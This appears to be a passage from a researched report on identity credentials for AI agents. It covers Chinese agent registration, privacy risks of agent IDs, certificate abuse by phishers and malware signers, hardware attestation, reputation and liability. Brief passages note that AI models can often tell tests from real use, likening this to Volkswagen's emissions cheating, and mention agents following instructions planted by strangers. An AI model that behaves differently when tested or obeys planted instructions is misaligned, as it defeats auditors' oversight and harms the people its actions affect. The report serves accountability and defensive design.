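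Red Date's chief executive is the paper's first author, and his co-authors work for SIC, CNNIC and the state office that keeps China's business register. The paper discloses this and discusses the weaknesses at length, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't inspect the system, and the paper reports no results from use. The public launch was due between July and September 2026. There was no news of it by early December, so the project may be late or may have started quietly.

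### Voluntary for now

Registration is voluntary under present law, but He and colleagues expect the pressure to register to grow as more services demand proof. The police ministry's ID service, on which the system depends, shows how that pressure can grow. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports that the service launched in July 2025 as a voluntary app. A year later, 40 million people had enrolled and had used it 280 million times, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026). Those enrolled were under 3% of the population and had used it about seven times each on average. But 25 laws, rules and policy documents now mention the service, and eight from the past year mention it or encourage organisations to prefer it.

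China is also building other agent registers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the government's May 2026 framework for agents discusses registration platforms and digital identities. Under the separate interconnection standards, officials had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes by July, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, began a trial of its own identity network in Xiamen on 18 September, its second city after Beijing. In Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), an academy official says the network should establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Publicly disclosing whom an agent represents would give up the anonymity that SIC's design offers.

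### The case for visible agent IDs

A shop harmed by a misbehaving agent may need to act long before any court does. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID that accompanies each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and would include or link to information about the system, such as test results, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

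In one example from Chan and colleagues, someone tells an agent to make scam calls, and it starts sub-agents with several AI companies. The phone service records each caller's ID. Investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and the companies' logs lead them to the user. Investigators could do much of this by tracing network addresses, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so in this case the IDs would mostly save time. In another example, an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums. If a forum only blocks the agent, it can still go elsewhere. But any forum could report the agent's ID to the company running it, which could stop it everywhere.

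An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent and its user, developer and operator. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and think naming the user may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

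They also list ways IDs could harm privacy. The times and details of an agent's actions could reveal its user. Once IDs exist, there will be pressure to attach more information to them, which is function creep again. A thief could steal a company's list matching agents to accounts, or a government could demand it. Outsiders could track an ID much as advertisers track browsers with cookies, then try to influence the agent's purchases or its user's vote. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to pick their targets.

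He and colleagues present their system as an alternative to making every agent identifiable, but in both proposals the shop sees an agent's ID and not its owner's name, and somebody else can connect the ID to the name. For Chan and colleagues that is the company that runs the AI, and in China it is the state. The proposals differ more in how long an ID lasts. The visible ID can be more private in this respect, because an ID that covers one chat session gives a data broker only a short trail, while a permanent address builds up a history for as long as the agent exists.

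### Proof of permission without a name

Many services need neither kind of ID because, as Flanagan points out, proof of permission doesn't have to name the person who gave it. A restaurant taking a £45 deposit, for instance, only needs to know that the payment will go through.

The argument is weaker where someone may later be legally liable for a mistake. Even then, the service can complete the transaction without the name, as long as it knows that someone can supply it if there is a dispute. The Chinese credential certifies roughly this, and a bank or an insurer could do the same.

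Hiding a user's name protects her only if other people could have sent the same request. A signature under Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signed requests, names the agent's developer, not its user. Millions of people may use a large company's agent, so its signature reveals little about any one of them. But if a student has built an agent for her blind brother, the signature identifies one household at every site he visits. Small developers could protect their users in the same way as large companies by signing through a shared service, but they would then depend on that service.

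### Intentions as well as visits

An agent's records can reveal more than a browsing history. Flanagan compares visiting several airline sites, which shows that someone may be travelling, with telling an agent to find a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

An instruction like this can also identify her. Suppose one person in 50 has the medical condition, one in 1,000 has an interview in that city that week, and one in ten would set that price limit. If these facts are independent, one person in 500,000 fits all three, or about two people in a city of a million. An airline's staff could narrow the request down that far without any leak from an identity system.

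People already reveal their intentions to search engines, and their searches can sometimes identify them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Within days New York Times reporters had identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A search goes to one company, but an agent may pass the same details to every hotel, airline and sub-agent it contacts, in a form that software can easily sort.

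Information in an agent's token can be used against the user even when nobody identifies her. A seller who learns that a customer will pay up to £200 has little reason to charge her £150. A restaurant that sees the spending limit in an agent's token has a weaker claim if the agent overspends, but it also learns how much it can charge. It is better for the payment service to see the limit and for the restaurant to see only that the payment is approved.

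An agent could in principle reveal less about its user than she would reveal by acting herself. Someone who doesn't want to read through 300 flights has to tell the airline's site what she is looking for. An agent running on her own computer can download the whole list and apply her conditions there, so the airline learns only which flight she bought. Most of today's agents, however, send their work to the AI company's servers, and that company then holds her whole instruction and a record of everything the agent did.

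### Where agents make tracking worse

Agents make it easier to link a person's activity because they reveal the person's intentions, though this is mainly a result of how people build them. Services can limit the harm by asking only for the information a transaction requires, and agents can help by not disclosing their users' reasons. It is harder to avoid exposing information to the AI company that runs the agent, which will often know more about the user than any login provider did.

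Matching records through a shared identifier should be easier to prevent for agents than for people. An agent can keep a separate key for each of a thousand services, which would be impractical for a person carrying cards. But designers have so far mostly chosen identifiers that stay the same everywhere, as with the Chinese addresses and Estonia's planned codes. Security features can also create such an identifier by accident. If an agent uses one key at every service to prove possession of its tokens, the public key identifies it everywhere, even if the provider has computed a separate identifier for each service.

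Function creep is a worse problem with agents than with ID cards. A shop that asks every customer for an ID card loses the impatient ones and hears complaints from the rest, which has always limited the practice a little. An agent can present a credential in a few milliseconds and doesn't object, so a service loses nothing by asking for more than it needs, and the user may never find out that it asked.

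The conflict between anonymity and traceability recurs with AI agents in much the same form. Finding the person behind a harmful agent requires someone to hold the link between them, and people have to trust whoever holds it. Splitting the link between two bodies helps most when they answer to different authorities. A bank and a court in different countries would be harder to compel together than two offices of one government, though an honest investigator would also wait longer.

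## What a verified identity does not prove

A service that knows who owns an agent still has to decide whether to trust the agent, because a genuine credential proves little about its holder's conduct. A web certificate, for example, shows that whoever runs a site controls its domain name, which a thief can do as easily as a bank.

### Phishing sites with valid certificates

Suppose a thief registers mybank-login.example for a phishing site that imitates a bank to collect passwords. He applies for a certificate, and the certificate authority issues it after confirming that he controls the name. The authority has made no mistake, and visitors' browsers correctly show a secure connection to the thief's site.

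The security company PhishLabs found that 49% of phishing sites had certificates in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier (CircleID, *Half of Phishing Sites in the Wild Have SSL Certificates*, 2018). Kim, Cho and colleagues looked up 8.8 million phishing addresses from 2015 to mid-2020 in the public certificate logs and found certificates for the domains behind 66.7% of them (*Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, 2021). The researchers also posed as phishers, obtained certificates and then reported them as abusive. The certificate authorities rarely cancelled these certificates. They also accepted keys that phishing sites had already used, though industry rules require them to keep records for spotting such applicants.

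Phishing sites now commonly have certificates. *Phishing falls as attackers turn to AI & encryption* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 95.2% of the phishing attempts the security company Zscaler saw in 2025 came over encrypted connections. Zscaler sells tools for inspecting such traffic, and its figure counts attempts, not sites. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) collected 33,387 scans of phishing pages between April and August 2026, and 45% of them were on free hosting platforms. Such a platform's own certificate usually covers every customer's page, so a phisher there doesn't need to apply for one. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), a study of Danish sites, found that no single feature of a certificate reliably identifies a phishing site, because honest sites now share many of the features that once looked suspicious.

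Let's Encrypt has argued since 2015 that certificate authorities are badly placed to judge what a site publishes, and that browsers' lists of dangerous sites do this better. That division of work is reasonable, but most visitors didn't know about it. A 2021 Google study found that only 11% of participants knew precisely what the browser's padlock icon meant, and Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral symbol in 2023.

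### The company name in the address bar

Certificate authorities also sell a more expensive extended-validation certificate. The authority spends days or weeks checking that the applicant is a registered company, and browsers used to show the company's legal name and country beside the web address. A thief copying a bank's site could not easily get a certificate in the bank's name, so an alert visitor might notice that the name was missing.

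*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether visitors noticed a website's verified company name. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of browsers in each group.

| On pages with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
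| Saved card details used when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits in which the user opened the site's security details | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first three rows. The difference in the last row is real, but people who saw the name were much less likely to do anything with the details after opening them, so many of the extra clicks may have been accidents.

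The experiment imitated an attacker with a perfect copy of a site and a convincing address. The missing name might have mattered more if the address had been obviously wrong. At one of the 20 most-visited sites, people who couldn't see the name did open fewer pages.

The researchers also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw the wrong country code beside the company name, such as Mexico's or Russia's. Their comfort with logging in didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw the right code, and at most 8% of any group mentioned the odd code. The weakness is real because a company name is unique only within one registry. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payments company, and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it, spending about $177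 in total. Chrome and Firefox removed the company name from the address bar in 2019.

### Malware with valid signatures

Software makers sign their programs with a similar kind of certificate. The maker uses its key to sign a fingerprint of the file, and Windows then displays the publisher's name and gives fewer warnings. A trusted timestamp can keep the signature valid after the certificate expires, because it shows that the file was signed before then.

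In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million unwanted or malicious Windows files with signatures. Many of the signatures were crude copies that Windows rejects, but 228,206 of the files were outright malware signed with certificates from recognised authorities. The authorities had cancelled only 17.6% of those certificates, and 91,346 of the malware files still passed Windows's signature check when the researchers wrote. For 3,789 of the abused certificates, cancellation is no longer possible. Windows requires the issuing authority's certificate to sign the cancellation, and that certificate had expired or been cancelled, or the authority had closed.

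Criminals can sign malware under a verified identity by stealing a software maker's key, impersonating a company or setting one up. Intrinsec's *The EV Signature Market* (2024) puts the black-market price of an extended-validation signing certificate at $2,000 to $6,000. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that charged thousands of dollars to sign other criminals' malware, including fake Microsoft Teams installers that led to ransomware. The group obtained more than 1,000 certificates from Microsoft's own signing service, very likely by using the stolen identities of people in the United States and Canada. A timestamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires, so the certificates' 72-hour lifetime gave little protection.

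*The history of AppSuite* (Walton, 2025) traces one group that registered real businesses in Panama, Malaysia and the United States and used at least 26 signing certificates over seven years. After certificate authorities cancelled some of them, the group registered another company and obtained more. The certificates named companies that legally existed, so they did not contain the kind of false statement that can expose an impersonator.

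### Changes behind an agent's credential

An agent's credential usually covers a name and a key, so it can stay valid after the agent changes, whereas a software signature stops matching if anyone alters a byte of the signed file. Suppose a hotel tests a travel company's booking agent on Monday and is satisfied. On Tuesday the company switches to a cheaper model, adds an instruction to press for refunds and connects a new payment tool. On Wednesday the agent logs in with the same key, and the hotel can't tell from the login that anything has changed. The company may not know about every change itself, because an AI laboratory can update a model without renaming it, and other firms may run the tools.

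An unchanged agent can also respond differently to the same request, granting a refund once and refusing it the next time. Its language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 times it meets a certain situation. A tester who tries that situation 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing nothing wrong. If 4,000 copies of the agent then meet the situation once each, the chance that at least one does harm is about 98% (1 − 0.999^4000).

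### Adding more to the credential

Under earlier designs, an agent with a valid identity and a high reputation could secretly switch to a malicious model, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. A configuration fingerprint would reveal this and other changes. The operator computes it from the model's weights, the instructions and the list of tools, and an issuer signs it. The paper proposes an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a key and a signed link to a human owner.

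A signed fingerprint proves what the operator declared, but an operator can declare one model and run another. Ramil and colleagues propose catching this by comparing the agent's behaviour with what the declared model should do. That should work if the operator always runs the other model, but an operator who used it for one request in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of escaping a check of 100 requests. A company that rents its model can't compute the fingerprint of the weights, so the laboratory that provides the model would have to supply it. Harmless corrections to the instructions also change the fingerprint, so a service that rejected every new fingerprint would keep turning away honest agents.

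**Hardware attestation** makes it harder for an operator to lie about which software an agent runs. Some processors can fingerprint the programs they load and sign the result with a key that the chip's maker controls or has certified. A service that checks this signature learns that a genuine chip started that exact software. If the agent's login key exists only inside the protected part of the chip, the operator can't use it with a different program. Ramil and colleagues leave out such hardware so their design works on any machine.

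An agent's operator may be the attacker and may own the machine the agent runs on. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from servers with recent Intel chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge attestation for any software. The attack requires physical access, so attestation is more convincing when a large cloud company, rather than the agent's operator, holds the machine. Even genuine attestation covers only what the chip loaded, and a correctly loaded model can still make a bad decision or follow instructions that a stranger planted.

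**Safety certification** would help a service decide which fingerprints to accept. An auditor tests an agent and signs a statement that a particular version passed. That statement is useful if the tests resemble the agent's real work and the agent cannot detect that it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software, installed in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, had recognised official emissions tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading AI models could often tell a test from real use.

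Websites have already tried seals of good conduct. TRUSTe charged websites a fee to certify their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard compared certified sites with independent ratings and found that they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites had more reason to buy a seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. A certifier that has to pay when a certified agent does harm would have a stronger reason to test properly.

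**Reputation** shows that earlier customers of one identifier were satisfied, which is good evidence as long as the same software and owner remain behind it. An agent could complete 1,000 honest sales of £10, then take payment for ten orders of £5,000 and deliver nothing. Its success rate would still be 99%. Weighting sales by value would reduce that to 17%, but only after the victims had reported their losses. Malware distributors already do something similar. Zhao and colleagues found a certificate that had been used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it was used to sign malware, including a sample linked to the espionage group APT27.

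An owner with a ruined reputation can also start again under a new name. As He and colleagues acknowledge, platforms can't ban a person they can't recognise behind an agent, because she can register another one. Services can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but that would hurt an honest student with a new agent. They could also share an identifier for each owner, but that would allow the tracking that pairwise identifiers prevent.

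Combining attestation with certification would give a service reasonable evidence that an agent is running a version somebody tested. That is worth the expense for an agent that controls medical equipment. For an agent that books restaurants, a token with a low spending limit protects the customer more cheaply, whatever software the agent runs.

### From the action to the owner

Identity may matter more after something has gone wrong. He et al. argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are useful, but none gives a victim anyone to sue. That requires reliably tracing the action to an agent, and the agent to its principal. A court then has to decide whether the principal is legally responsible.

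A signed request is good evidence of which agent took an action, but it can't show which of several sub-agents sharing a key sent it. Many harmful actions also leave no signature. If an agent telephones a pensioner or fills in an ordinary web form, investigators need the same evidence as in any other case, such as phone records and network addresses.

Straw owners make it harder to trace an agent to the person responsible for it. A fraudster can pay or threaten someone to register an agent, or use a stolen identity, and the trace then works as designed but leads to the wrong person. He and colleagues say that every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Their system checks a person's face only once, however many agents she later registers, so one paid recruit could register a thousand. Repeating the check, for example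 at every tenth agent, would raise the price of hiring her, but it would also burden honest owners with large fleets.

Even if an agent can be traced, its victim may be unable to pursue the owner. In the Chinese system, only the authorities can trace an owner, and they may not do so over a £40 loss. If the owner lives abroad, no agreement yet obliges another country to help. He et al. expect countries with independent courts to refuse tracing requests from countries without them.

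Identity records can help investigators even when they are imperfect. Walton linked several malware campaigns partly because certificates from four authorities carried the same company registration number. Those records didn't identify the people in charge, but they let defenders recognise the group's next program.

### Who is liable in late 2026

Identifying an agent's principal doesn't settle whether she is liable for what the agent does. Otsuka and colleagues found no liability framework for autonomous agents anywhere as of April 2026. They note that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so courts apply older rules, with a few recent additions.

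Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which a person's software can make a binding contract that nobody reviewed. Courts have reached similar results. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore trading platform Quoine let a customer's program sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. An agent's owner probably can't escape a terrible deal by saying that she never wanted it, unless the other side knew of the error.

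A victim of injury or damage usually has to show that somebody was careless. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. If text planted by a stranger caused the agent to do the harm, a court might ask whether the owner had set sensible limits, but few rulings explain what counts as sensible.

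A revised EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys data, the manufacturer must pay, even without proof of carelessness. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to put it into national law. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of a hotel room that an agent booked for the wrong month.

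The person whom these rules hold responsible may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of damage, and its owner has £10,000. The expected damage is £10,000 a year, but she can't lose more than she owns, so the expected cost to her is £100. A safeguard that costs £500 a year and halves the risk would prevent £5,000 of expected damage a year but save her only £50. If she thinks only of her own money, she won't buy it. A company can create the same situation deliberately by putting its agents in a subsidiary that has almost no money.

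Compulsory insurance would protect claimants when an agent's owner is insolvent. It would also protect them against straw owners if the policy paid out regardless of who had registered the agent. A credential showing that an insurer covers claims up to £50,000 would be more useful to a hotel than the owner's name, and it could leave the name out. But insurers have to be willing to sell the cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI in January 2026.

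Traceability is therefore a good reason to identify agents whose owners have assets and can be taken to court, as is true of most businesses, but it is a weak defence against the people behind Fox Tempest.

### How far these failures carry over

Dishonest people will also obtain genuine credentials for agents. A thief can get a domain name and a key for almost nothing, and most issuers of agent credentials check little more than whether the applicant controls the domain name. A person may be reassured by a browser's padlock icon, and although an agent isn't, a developer can make the same mistake by writing a rule that admits any verified agent.

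Visitors to websites with extended validation certificates ignored the verified company name because they had come to do something else. This is less of a problem for agents, because software can compare a company's registration number at every login. But someone still has to tell the software which number to expect, and an agent looking for an unfamiliar seller has no expected number to compare.

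A credential tells you less about how its holder will behave when the holder is an AI agent than when it is a signed file. The files that Fox Tempest signed stayed the same after signing, so antivirus companies could recognise them. An agent can change its model, instructions and tools while its credential stays the same, and it can act differently even when none of these has changed.

AI agents also worsen the problem of uncompensated harm. A dangerous driver can be in only one car at a time, but one verified owner can be responsible for thousands of agents and become liable for far more than she could pay. Insurance or a deposit proportional to what the agents are allowed to spend would reduce this problem, but an identity check alone would not.
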